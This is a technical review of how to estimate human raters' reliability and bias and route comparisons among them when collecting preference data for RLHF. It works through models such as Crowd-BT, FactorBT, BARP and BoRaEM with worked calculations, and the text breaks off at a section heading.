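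Two unbiased raters with reliabilities of 2 and 0.5 pick the better response 94% and 67% of the time when it is better by 1.4 (d = 1.4), a difference of 27 percentage points. The difference shrinks to 7 points when the responses are nearly tied (d = 0.2) and to 5 points when one is obviously better (d = 6). If both raters have to work, the reliable one should get the comparisons of middling difficulty, which the router can identify only by estimating d. If the router can instead give the reliable rater more work, most of the gain probably comes from doing so.

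Matching raters to comparisons matters more if a rater's reliability depends on the subject. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each rater a separate reliability, β, for each category of prompt. Suppose a lawyer has a reliability of 2 on law and 0.5 on music, and a musician has the reverse. When one response is better by 1, sending each prompt to the rater who specializes in its subject gives 88% correct labels, while random assignment gives 75%. However, with 100 raters and ten subjects, the router has to estimate 1,000 reliabilities instead of 100. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the reliabilities are known, and suggest estimating them from past data in practice.

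### A biased label can be corrected

A preference label only adds evidence to a dataset, and the developer can later change how much weight it gets. By contrast, finding out that a judge was too harsh doesn't undo the time someone has already spent in jail.

Suppose one response is better by 1, but the developer has no idea which. If an unbiased rater with β = 1 picks one, it is 73% likely to be the better response. If the rater is equally reliable but has a known bias of one logit towards the first response, that response is only 64% likely to be better when the rater picks it, and the second is 81% likely to be better when the rater picks that instead. The developer can allow for the bias without asking anybody to judge the comparison again.

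Fisher information measures how much this rater's bias costs. It describes how precisely data pin down an unknown quantity. If each label carries information I, an estimate from n independent labels has a standard error of roughly 1/√(nI). To find I for the quality difference, let y be 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of that choice. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to d is β(y − p). Its variance is the Fisher information:

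I = β²p(1 − p).

Liu and colleagues use this formula for unbiased raters. A known bias changes only p. The results below are for two equally good responses.

| Rater | p | Information per label | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, no bias | 0.50 | 0.250 | 100 |
| β = 1, known bias of one logit | 0.73 | 0.197 | 127 |
| β = 0.5, no bias | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 400 |

The known bias reduces the information by about 21%, while halving the reliability reduces it by 75%. The bias would have to reach 2.6 logits to have as large an effect, and a rater with that much bias would pick the first of two equal responses 93% of the time. A router for preference data should therefore be fairly tolerant of biases it can measure, whereas only the judges' thresholds mattered for the 2018 router.

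The correction fails if the bias is unknown. Suppose the developer assumes that the biased rater is unbiased. The rater picks the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time, so the developer concludes that the first response is better by 1. More labels of the same kind only make the wrong estimate look more certain, because the developer can use them to estimate the sum βd + b but not βd and b separately.

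Showing the responses in random order prevents this error. If the developer then ignores the rater's position bias, the bias acts as extra noise and removes 38% of the information instead of 21%, but equally good responses still come out as equal. Random order doesn't correct a preference for long responses, because the longer response is still longer when it comes second. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to score length as quality.

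Even a known bias does harm if training doesn't account for it, because the standard loss treats every label as if it came from the same person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes one way to correct for bias before training. Its method estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, which gives the probability of each label for each true preference. It then uses these matrices to infer the most probable preference in every comparison, discards ties, and trains on the rest.

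Correction also reduces the loss from trying out new raters. A new rater's first labels are hard to interpret, but they become more useful once the router has learned the rater's bias. In the bail setting, the loss from trying out a bad judge is never recovered.

The 75% figure applies only to equally good responses. When one response is better, a more reliable rater is not always more informative. If d is 1, a rater with a reliability of 5 provides 0.17 units of information per label, while a rater with a reliability of 2.5 provides 0.44. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains why. A rater who never makes mistakes shows which response is better but not by how much, while occasional mistakes reveal that the difference is small. By the formula above, information rises with reliability until the rater picks the better response about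 92% of the time. Typical agreement rates suggest that raters do so roughly 84% of the time, so greater reliability should still help for most comparisons.

### Information instead of reward

Thompson sampling was designed for problems in which each choice brings an observable reward. Slivkins and Vaughan (2013), in *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets*, argue that assigning tasks to workers is usually different, because each answer brings information whose value is not immediately clear. They add that the goal is to end up with good solutions to the tasks, rather than as much information as possible. They make an exception for work whose quality the employer can observe immediately, where the usual methods apply more directly.

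A rater's performance is easiest to observe on gold items, because their right answers are already settled. For the same reason, the rater's labels on these items add nothing to the dataset.

Thompson sampling undervalues actions that only provide information. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) points out that the method never chooses an action that would reveal the best option but could not itself be the best. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study an extreme case in which an agent can either act and receive a reward between 0 and 1 that it never sees, or ask a human about their preferences and receive a reward of −1. Asking has that same reward in every world that Thompson sampling could draw, so it is never the best action. The agent therefore never asks, and its regret grows in proportion to time. Information-directed sampling, which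 weighs the expected loss from an action against the information gained, keeps regret growing more slowly.

A router that used Thompson sampling to choose between gold items and ordinary comparisons would have the same problem. It would never use a gold item, because gold items take a rater's time and produce no useful label, so the organiser would have to decide separately how many to use. Choosing between raters is less of a problem, because an unfamiliar rater might be the best and so sometimes gets the highest draw.

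*Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) precisely models a version of this problem. An algorithm has to find the right answer to one multiple-choice question by asking workers from several groups, called crowds, whose quality it doesn't know. After each answer, it decides whether to stop and, if not, which crowd to ask next. It aims for a low total cost and a low chance of error. Unlike an algorithm for an ordinary bandit problem, it collects opinions rather than rewards and has to work out the answer from them.

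A crowd's quality depends on its gap, the difference between the shares of workers who choose the two most common answers. The cost of reaching a confident answer is roughly proportional to the price per answer divided by the square of the gap, so a crowd with half the gap needs about four times as many answers. The Fisher calculation gives the same ratio because halving a rater's reliability roughly halves the gap when two responses are close in quality.

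Abraham and colleagues then define a "virtual reward" for asking a crowd, which rises with the crowd's gap. They estimate the gap from the answers so far and apply standard bandit algorithms to these rewards. In their Thompson sampling version, the algorithm draws a gap for each crowd from an approximate posterior that treats the crowd's current majority answer as correct. In simulations with three crowds and two possible answers, Thompson sampling cost about 40% as much as choosing crowds at random when one crowd had a gap of 0.3 and the others had no gap. It cost 70% as much when the other crowds had gaps of 0.1, and between 80% and 90% as much when they had gaps of 0.2. (Abraham and colleagues equate a gap of 0.3 with 80% correct answers, but by their own definition the figure is 65%.) They proved guarantees for a different algorithm and left the analysis of the Thompson sampling version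 open.

This model assumes that the right answer is the most common one in every crowd, but in preference data a strong bias can make the wrong answer more common. If the second response is better by 0.5, raters with β = 1 and a bias of one logit towards the first response will choose the first 62% of the time. Collecting more votes from such raters makes the wrong answer look more certain. The model also treats each question separately, so what the algorithm learns about a crowd doesn't carry over to the next one. Preference datasets often have a single vote per comparison, so a router can learn about raters only by combining evidence from many comparisons.

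### What should the router maximise?

The most obvious goal is label accuracy, the share of labels that pick the better response. This is the right goal if the developer will use the labels without adjusting for who gave them, but it can favour the wrong rater if the developer will correct for bias.

Suppose one response is better by 0.5 and appears first in half of the comparisons. Rater X has a reliability of 2 and a known bias of two logits towards the first response. Rater Y has a reliability of 1 and no bias. X picks the better response 61% of the time and Y 62%, so a router that maximises accuracy would choose Y. But after correcting for X's bias, a label from X provides 0.48 units of information, twice the 0.24 from Y.

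Information about quality is a better goal when the training accounts for each rater's bias. A real reward model has many parameters, and a label is less useful if it repeats what earlier labels have shown. Liu and colleagues handle this by choosing, at each step, the combination of comparison and rater that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible values for all the parameters at once. Their theory covers reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. The gain from collecting informative labels also depends on the budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), which is about selecting responses to compare, not selecting raters, found that choosing by information gain worked best when labels were scarce. With a nearly unlimited budget, a method based on voting rules produced better rankings.

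The router also needs information about the raters. Near-ties give the most information about quality if the rater's parameters are known, and they are also good for measuring bias. But they give almost no information about a rater's reliability, because the Fisher information about reliability is d²p(1 − p), which is zero when the two responses are equally good. To measure reliability, the router needs comparisons with a clear winner that it can identify independently.

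How much effort to put into learning about raters depends on whether the developer will use them again. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the less an algorithm is guaranteed to lose while sampling, the larger the worst-case error in its final recommendation must be. Russo (2018), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, explains that this is a weakness of Thompson sampling because, in the long run, it almost always samples the option that looks best and so takes a very long time to confirm that the alternatives are worse. His modified version regularly tests a close competitor instead, which would suit a pilot round meant to choose raters for a larger project. Ordinary Thompson sampling makes more sense if the labels collected during sampling are the product.

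The developer ultimately wants a better trained model. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) make this the explicit goal in a small setting they call a hidden utility bandit. At each step, an agent either takes an action, whose benefit it receives but cannot see, or gives up some benefit to ask one of several teachers which of two items is better. In their simplest example, the agent has found an apple worth 8 and a banana worth 2 but doesn't know these values. It gives up one turn to ask an expert, learns that apples are better, and collects apples from then on. A question is worth asking only if the answer could improve later actions by more than the benefit given up. The agent plans several steps ahead, which is feasible because the problem has few items and the teachers' reliabilities are given.

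A router for a real dataset can't calculate each label's effect on the final model, because that effect appears only after training, combined with the effects of thousands of other labels. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) takes a more practical approach by selecting all the comparisons before labelling begins, with the aim of limiting how far the final choice of responses falls short of the best one. This avoids waiting for each label, but the selection can't be adjusted based on what the labels show about raters.

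All of these goals assume a single quality difference to estimate. If raters want different things, the developer first has to decide whose preferences count. The 2026 review by Liu, Shi and Sun lists these options: the average across people, the preferences of a subgroup or an individual, and a compromise that is robust to disagreement. A rater who is informative about one of these may tell the developer little about another.

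Once the developer has chosen a target and plans to correct for bias, the information formula can replace the missing risk scores. The router can draw values of β, b and d from their posteriors, calculate β²p(1 − p) for every possible pairing, and use these weights to match raters to comparisons, much as the 2018 router used p − c. The weights don't include the information a label would give about the rater, so the organiser would still have to reserve part of the budget for gold items and overlap.

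## Can reliability and bias be learned without correct answers?

A router that matches raters to comparisons needs estimates of each rater's reliability and bias. Gold items provide some evidence, but they take up raters' time and add no labels to the dataset. The router could learn much faster if it also used ordinary comparisons, which have no known correct answers. This is largely possible, because raters who judge by quality tend to agree with one another.

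Suppose raters A, B and C have judged the same comparisons. A and B agree on 74% of them, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If the raters make mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate whichever response is better, we can calculate each rater's accuracy from these three figures. Let e be twice a rater's accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For any two raters, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their values of e. The products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so A's e is the square root of 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12, which is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

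The method has two weaknesses. First, the products would be the same if all three values of e had the opposite sign, so the agreement rates also fit raters who are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Second, real raters' mistakes are often correlated, as the majority votes in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* suggested. Every method that learns about raters from their choices has some version of these problems and needs either assumptions or extra data to deal with them.

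### Five models of a rater

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, the oldest, gives each rater a confusion matrix. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) instead adds a rater term to the Bradley–Terry model to create Crowd-BT. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, BoRaEM, that uses the Boltzmann-rational model, which multiplies the quality difference by the rater's reliability.

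Two other models account for rater bias. FactorBT, from *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019), accounts for raters who respond to irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. BARP, from *Bias-aware ranking from pairwise comparisons* (Ferrara, Bonchi and colleagues, 2024), accounts for raters who favour or disfavour a group of items.

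The table gives each model's formula for a comparison of two responses. As before, d is the quality of the first response minus the quality of the second, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

| Model | Chance that the rater picks the first response | What differs between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | a if the first is better, c if the second is better | a and c |
| Crowd-BT | qσ(d) + (1 − q)σ(−d) | q, the chance of following quality rather than its reverse |
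| Boltzmann-rational | σ(βd) | Reliability β |
| FactorBT | qσ(d) + (1 − q)σ(b·x) | q, and a bias b for each irrelevant feature x |
| BARP | σ(d + b(g₁ − g₂)) | Bias b towards a group |

The Dawid–Skene model can represent position bias. For example, a rater with a = 0.95 and c = 0.40 picks the first response 95% of the time when it is better, but also 40% of the time when it is worse. The model has no term for difficulty, so it predicts as many mistakes on obvious comparisons as on near-ties. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* partly avoids this by adding "tie" as a third possible answer, so that near-ties have their own category.

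The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm can fit the model without correct answers by alternating between estimating the answers and estimating the raters' error rates. Suppose one rater is currently estimated to be right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The first rater picks response A and the other two pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are now 0.9/0.1 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, although the majority chose B. The algorithm then counts 0.8 of a right answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the others. After doing this for every comparison, it recalculates the raters' error rates and uses them to estimate the answers again.

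Crowd-BT and the Boltzmann-rational model imply different kinds of mistakes by unreliable raters. A rater who picks the better response 62% of the time when it is better by 1 fits either the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 0.5 or Crowd-BT with q = 0.765. When one response is better by 6, the Boltzmann-rational rater picks it 95% of the time and the Crowd-BT rater only 76%. The Boltzmann-rational model suits people who read both responses but have trouble telling them apart. Crowd-BT suits people who sometimes answer without reading, because they keep making mistakes however obvious the comparison is.

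Neither model has a term for bias. Bugakova and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT sets q near 0.5 for a rater who reacts to position, where the formula gives 0.5 for every comparison and the rater's labels have no influence. The labels may still contain information, as the known-bias calculations for preference data showed.

FactorBT keeps that information. In this model, a rater judges by quality with probability q and otherwise by irrelevant features alone. Each feature is coded as x = 1 if only the first item has it, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Each rater has a separate bias for each feature, so the model can cover length and formatting as well as position. But the organiser has to list the features in advance and be sure they are irrelevant. That is reasonable for position but questionable for length, since a longer answer may be better because it contains more.

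FactorBT also assumes that bias affects a fixed share of answers. If a rater judges by quality 80% of the time and otherwise always picks the first response, they will pick a terrible first response 20% of the time. In the formula from the previous section, σ(βd + b), bias matters mainly when the responses are close in quality. If the first response is worse by 6, a rater with β = 1 and b = 1 picks it less than 1% of the time. Raters may well make both kinds of mistake.

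BARP comes closest to the group-specific thresholds in Valera and colleagues' model of judges. In its formula, g₁ and g₂ are 1 if the corresponding response belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. A rater with b = 0.5 is equally likely to choose either response when the group's response is worse by 0.5, which corresponds to a judge with a lower threshold for one group than for the other. Ferrara and colleagues report that their method recovers individual evaluators' biases "extremely well" in tests on synthetic and real data. BARP has no reliability term, so it treats all raters as equally careful.

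For AI responses, the group terms often cancel. If the prompt is about a religion, both responses usually are too, so g₁ − g₂ is zero and BARP can't use the comparison to estimate the rater's attitude to that religion. It can use only comparisons where the group terms differ, for example when only one response uses a regional dialect.

A router could combine these ideas by modeling the chance that a rater picks the first response as σ(βd + b·x), where the features x include position, length and group membership. Each rater would have one reliability β and several biases b, and estimating them would take more labels.

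### What choices alone cannot show

Even unlimited data would leave some of these quantities undetermined, because different values can predict exactly the same choices.

The data can show, for example, that one rater is twice as reliable as another, but not how reliable either is in absolute terms. Probabilities in the Boltzmann-rational model depend only on the product of a rater's reliability β and the score difference d. If two raters have reliabilities of 2 and 1, halving both and doubling every score difference changes none of the probabilities. An algorithm therefore has to fix the scale by convention. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, suggest setting the average reliability to 1, while Shejole and colleagues fix the spread of the scores. Either choice is harmless within one project. Comparing raters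 across projects requires some shared comparisons, since an average reliability of 1 means something different in a pool of experts than in a pool of beginners.

The data also don't determine the signs of the scores and reliabilities. Flipping the sign of every score and every reliability leaves the product βd unchanged, so the data are also consistent with most raters deliberately picking the worse response. The three-rater example has the same ambiguity, and assuming that most raters do better than chance resolves it.

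A bias that all raters share is harder to deal with, because it can't be distinguished from quality. Suppose three raters have biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 towards responses in a regional dialect. If we add 0.5 to the score of every dialect response and subtract 0.5 from each bias, the biases become −0.3, 0 and 0.3, but BARP predicts the same choices. The router could therefore treat the middle rater as unbiased and overestimate the quality of dialect responses. Ordinary comparisons show only how a rater's group bias differs from other raters'. Estimating its absolute size requires an assumption, such as that the biases average zero.

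The same applies to a shared preference for long responses, but not to a shared preference for the response shown first. If the organiser randomises the order of the responses, the router can measure position bias even if every rater has it.

A more basic problem arises when each response appears in only one comparison, judged by one rater. The model can then fit any choice by giving the chosen response a higher score. No choice counts as a mistake, so the data can't show how reliable the rater is. The datasets researchers usually use to test these models don't have this problem. For example, FaceAge, a set of comparisons between photographs of faces, has about 55 comparisons per face. But a response from an AI model may appear only once. To learn about the rater who judged it, the router would need either other raters' votes on the same comparison or a reward model that predicts the response's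 score from similar responses. A reward model trained on these raters' choices would also learn any bias they share.

Finally, a split vote doesn't reveal why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study what organisers can learn about a single comparison from different kinds of data. Suppose 70% of votes favour response A. At least three populations would produce this result:

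- Everyone slightly prefers A, and picks it 70% of the time.
- 70% of people always prefer A, and 30% always prefer B.
- 40% always prefer A, and 60% have no preference and choose at random.

In the first population, the dissenting votes are noise, and more votes would help. In the second, they reflect lasting differences in taste. In the third, many people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if votes can't be linked to raters, and raters must choose one response, researchers can learn only the average preference from the data. The proof assumes that people with no preference are equally likely to choose either response. If they tended to pick whichever came first, even the average would be unreliable.

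Asking the same people again distinguishes these three populations. Two different raters disagree 42% of the time in all three, but a rater asked twice would contradict their own earlier answer 42% of the time in the first, never in the second, and 30% of the time in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates is exactly half the variance due to lasting differences between people. They also show that organisers need both repeats and abstentions for a complete picture, since letting people abstain would measure how many have no preference.

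This takes a lot of data. The simulations used 512 single votes per comparison and up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with the option to abstain. The guarantee of classifying one such comparison correctly with 95% confidence would require about 36,000 single votes and 9,000 repeats, although far fewer may be enough in practice. No preference dataset collects nearly that much data per comparison, so a router would have to pool data from many comparisons and assume that raters behave similarly across them.

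The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a related result, that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. For example, in one population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so separate votes cannot tell them apart. A ranking of all three responses would distinguish these populations, and so would two comparisons from one rater, because someone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population but not in the second. A router that records who cast each vote can therefore learn more than an analyst with anonymous votes, but only if raters judge several related responses.

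### Extra data that resolve the ambiguity

Gold items determine the sign of a rater's reliability, because they show whether the rater picks the better response more often than not. If the organiser also has good estimates of how much better the right answers are, gold items determine the scale of reliability too. The formula for information about reliability, d²p(1 − p), implies that gold items are most useful when a typical rater gets them right about 92% of the time. With β = 1, fifty such items would give an estimate of the rater's reliability with a standard error of 0.21. Easy items are mainly useful for catching people who aren't reading. Fifty very easy items, with d = 6, would give a standard error of 0.47.

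Gold items can also reveal a shared bias, but only if the organiser designs them for that purpose. If the right answer is always the longer response, raters who prefer long responses will score well. Including items where the shorter response is clearly better would reveal this preference. The people who decide the right answers may share the raters' bias, and then gold items won't reveal it.

Raters can be compared when they judge the same comparisons. If their mistakes are independent, three such raters are enough to estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree, as in the opening example. But raters who share a bias also agree with one another, so overlap alone can make a biased group look reliable and an unbiased rater outside it look careless.

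Swapping the order of the responses isolates position bias. Suppose a rater picks A 88% of the time when A comes first, and picks B 50% of the time when B comes first. The log odds of picking the first response are then about 2 and 0. Their average, 1, is the bias towards the first position, and half their difference, also 1, is βd. Neither calculation requires a correct answer. A single rater won't judge one pair often enough to give these percentages, so the router would have to combine data from many pairs. If the swapped pair goes back to the same rater, it also serves as one of Saravanan and colleagues' repeats, provided the rater doesn't remember the first answer.

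To measure bias towards a group, the organiser can write matched pairs, which are two responses that differ only in a group attribute, such as regional dialect versus standard spelling. If the attribute is irrelevant to quality, d is zero, and the rater's choices measure the bias directly. A rater who picks the dialect version 62% of the time has a bias of about 0.5. Matched pairs can also detect a bias that every rater shares, because the organiser has fixed the quality difference in advance.

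However, this method needs many matched pairs. After 100, the standard error of the estimated bias is about 0.21, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, addresses the same problem in algorithm audits by calculating the smallest disparity an audit can detect in a group of a given size. Raters may also notice what a matched pair is testing and answer differently.

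A variation also produces useful labels. The organiser asks raters to compare response A in dialect with response B in standard spelling, then A in standard spelling with B in dialect. If rewriting a response doesn't change its quality, any change in how often raters pick A comes from their attitude to the dialect, and the two comparisons together still show which response is better.

### How BoRaEM estimates scores and reliability together

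BoRaEM learns about raters and responses at once, without gold items. Its data are comparisons, each with a winner, a loser and a rater. For each comparison, let d now be the winner's score minus the loser's, and let z = βd. The algorithm searches for the scores and reliabilities that make the observed choices most likely, which means maximizing the sum of log σ(z). This is difficult because z is the product of two unknowns and the logistic function leaves no simple formula for the maximum.

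The algorithm handles the logistic function by introducing an extra random variable, ω, for each comparison. This variable has a Pólya-Gamma distribution, which has the convenient property that

σ(z) = ½ e^(z/2) × the average of e^(−ωz²/2).

If ω were known, the logarithm of each term would be z/2 − ωz²/2, plus a constant. That is a parabola, whose maximum is easy to find. Since ω is unknown, BoRaEM replaces it with its expected value under the current estimates:

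κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z), or ¼ when z is 0.

The value of κ falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.19 at z = 2 and 0.12 at z = 4. Calculating κ for every comparison is the expectation step of the EM algorithm.

In the maximisation step, BoRaEM holds the scores fixed and calculates each rater's reliability as

β = Σd / (2Σκd²),

where the sums cover all of that rater's comparisons. Suppose the current estimate of a rater's reliability is 0.8. The rater has picked a response that scores 2 higher than the alternative, another that scores 1 higher, and a third that scores 1 lower. The sum of d is 2. The values of κ are 0.21, 0.24 and 0.24, which makes the denominator 2.61. The new estimate is therefore 0.77. In practice, the algorithm also uses a prior that pulls reliabilities towards zero, and with its default setting the estimate drops to 0.43. The prior matters less for raters with more comparisons.

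BoRaEM then holds the reliabilities fixed and updates the scores by solving a set of linear equations, in which each comparison has weight β²κ. A rater with zero reliability has no effect on the scores. If a rater's reliability is negative, the algorithm treats the rater's choices as evidence for the other response. It alternates between the two updates several times, then shifts the scores so that they average zero and rescales them to a standard spread. It repeats the whole process until the fit stops improving.

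All scores start at zero and all reliabilities at 0.8, which favours the solution where most raters are better than chance. The scores must be updated before the reliabilities, although the published pseudocode does the reverse. If the reliabilities were updated first, while all scores were zero, the prior would set every reliability to zero, and every score would then stay at zero.

Shejole and colleagues prove that each round improves the fit and that the algorithm settles at a solution that small changes can't improve, though it may not be the best overall. They also prove that each maximisation step comes close to the best answer for that step, but under conditions that real data don't meet. Scores must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even the best item would beat the worst only 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must also be at least proportional to the number of raters times the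 number of items. For FaceAge that product is 37 million, and the dataset has 250,249 comparisons. The evidence for the algorithm therefore comes from its experimental results.

BoRaEM produces a single estimate for each rater, but Thompson sampling needs random draws from a posterior. The Pólya-Gamma step can provide these if the algorithm draws ω at random instead of averaging it. With normal priors, each rater's reliability then has a normal distribution when the scores are fixed, and so do the scores when the reliabilities are fixed. Drawing ω, the reliabilities and the scores in turn yields samples from the posterior.

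### How much does it improve the scores?

Shejole and colleagues compared BoRaEM with other methods on two real datasets with known answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 raters judged which of two people looked older, and the correct answers came from the people's real ages. In the other dataset, 624 raters judged which of two passages was harder to read. Accuracy here is the share of pairs that the estimated scores put in the right order.

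| Method | FaceAge | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| BARP | 79.08% | 68.19% |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, estimating reliability improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The dataset's organisers had already removed raters who failed gold items with large age gaps, and each face appeared in enough comparisons for most remaining mistakes to cancel out. On the reading passages, BoRaEM gained 1.6 points and Crowd-BT gained 2.0. BoRaEM's clearest advantage was its speed on FaceAge, where it took under 7 seconds and Crowd-BT took 138.

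The differences grew when the researchers added simulated spammers to FaceAge. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As spammers rose to 44% of all raters, plain Bradley–Terry and BARP became much less accurate. BoRaEM and two earlier methods that also multiply the quality difference by reliability held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. These results appear only in charts. They show that the methods can detect crude spam, which an entrance test would also catch, but provide little evidence about differences between raters who have passed such a test.

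Estimating reliability can also make the scores worse. Xie and colleagues prove that when raters differ in reliability and the sample is very large, a model that estimates the differences gives strictly more precise scores than one that ignores them. But in Shejole and colleagues' simulations with 500 raters and no adversaries, plain Bradley–Terry did better when comparisons were scarce. The smallest simulated dataset had four comparisons per rater, too few to tell whether a rater was poor or unlucky.

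### Does it produce better language models?

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* tests whether better labels lead to a better trained model. Its method, RGPO, corrects the labels with the Dawid–Skene model, discards ties, and then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. The weighting is mild. At the setting used to test different weighting formulas, a comparison with unanimous votes gets a weight of 0.88, and one on which reliable raters split evenly still gets 0.5.

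The researchers trained two small language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two datasets with several votes per comparison. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two related training methods, with and without RGPO, and measured how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results, and 15 of these gains were statistically significant. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. For Qwen with the same data and training method, the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

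In the Llama experiment, most of the gain came from re-estimating the labels. With the new weighting but ordinary averaged labels, the Arena-Hard win rate was 42.5%, below that of plain DPO. With the re-estimated labels and no weighting, it was 45.4%.

This doesn't show that the gain came from learning about individual raters. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for simple averaging, so it trained on fewer ambiguous comparisons. Removing the comparisons in which raters reported the least confidence, instead of using RGPO, raised the Arena-Hard win rate to 45.2%, an increase about half as large as RGPO's. A more direct test would run the same procedure with identical error rates for every rater, but the reported experiments don't include one.

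The results on the other dataset, HelpSteer2, add to this doubt. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone whose vote appeared first in the list as one rater, everyone whose vote appeared second as another, and so on. Some of the largest gains still occurred there. For example, Llama's length-adjusted win rate with a training method called SimPO rose from 28.6% to 40.3%. The researchers found systematic differences between these artificial raters, but the method could hardly have learned the reliability of individual people from them.

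Using RGPO's estimates for assignment would also be risky. The average reliability score on MultiPref was 0.65. A few raters scored below 0.4, and most of them had labelled very few comparisons. A router that used the scores without accounting for how many comparisons each rater had labelled would stop assigning work to people it had hardly tried.

### Borrowing evidence from other raters

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026), short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, handles raters who have few labels by combining each rater's own data with the average across all raters. The method applies to ratings from 0 to 100 instead of pairwise choices. It assumes that a rater's score for a response is a slope times the reward model's score, plus an offset. A rater with a steep slope uses more of the scale, and a rater with a high offset gives every response a higher score.

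The final estimate of a rater's slope is a weighted average of the rater's own estimate and the population's. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of true slopes between raters and V is the error variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose τ² is 1, the average slope is 1, and a new rater's data suggest a slope of 2 with an error variance of 3. The weight is 0.25, so the final estimate is 1.25. With ten times as much data of the same kind, V drops to 0.3, the weight rises to 0.77, and the estimate becomes 1.77. PEBS treats offsets in the same way.

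Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters from PRISM, using some of each rater's scores to predict the rest. A single slope and offset for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting each rater separately reduced it to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% lower than the single fit. On PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful content is, PEBS reduced the error by 9.7% compared with the single fit.

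Most of this wouldn't help with comparisons, because a rater's offset applies to both responses and cancels out. On PRISM, correcting only the offsets gave an improvement of 7.5%, while correcting only the slopes gave 0.7%. Correcting a rater's scale also doesn't change which response the reward model ranks higher, as long as the slope is positive, so accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without PEBS. On MultiPref, where people give preferences instead of scores on a continuous scale, Raj's formula predicted an improvement of 18%, but the observed improvement was 0.5%.

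Raj reports larger gains from relabelling PRISM's preference pairs with the corrected reward and then training new models with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from raters outside the training data rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. Relabelling replaces people's choices with the reward model's, so the gain doesn't isolate the value of knowing about the raters.

The shrinkage formula is still useful for a router. BoRaEM's prior pulls the estimated reliability of a rater with little data towards zero, the reliability of someone who guesses. Pulling it towards the average reliability instead would make the router less likely to abandon new raters after one or two mistakes. Raj also tested whether demographic information could replace a rater's own data. Of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a statistically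 significant relationship with raters' scales, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. A router would therefore have to learn about raters mainly from their own work.

That takes a minimum amount of data. PEBS beat the single fit once it had five ratings per rater, but did worse with about three. Even with all the data, PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj recommends checking the effect on raters from minorities. When Raj fitted the corrections to each rater's earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the improvement on PRISM was 7.6%, only slightly smaller than before.

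## Are raters consistent enough for their record to predict anything?

A router sends more work to raters who have judged well so far. This helps only if a rater's reliability and bias carry over from one batch to the next. The answers don't have to be stable, because even a rater with constant reliability will sometimes answer a close comparison differently the second time. Most studies measure the stability of answers, so they are indirect tests of whether reliability and bias carry over.

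### Contradictory scores in two datasets

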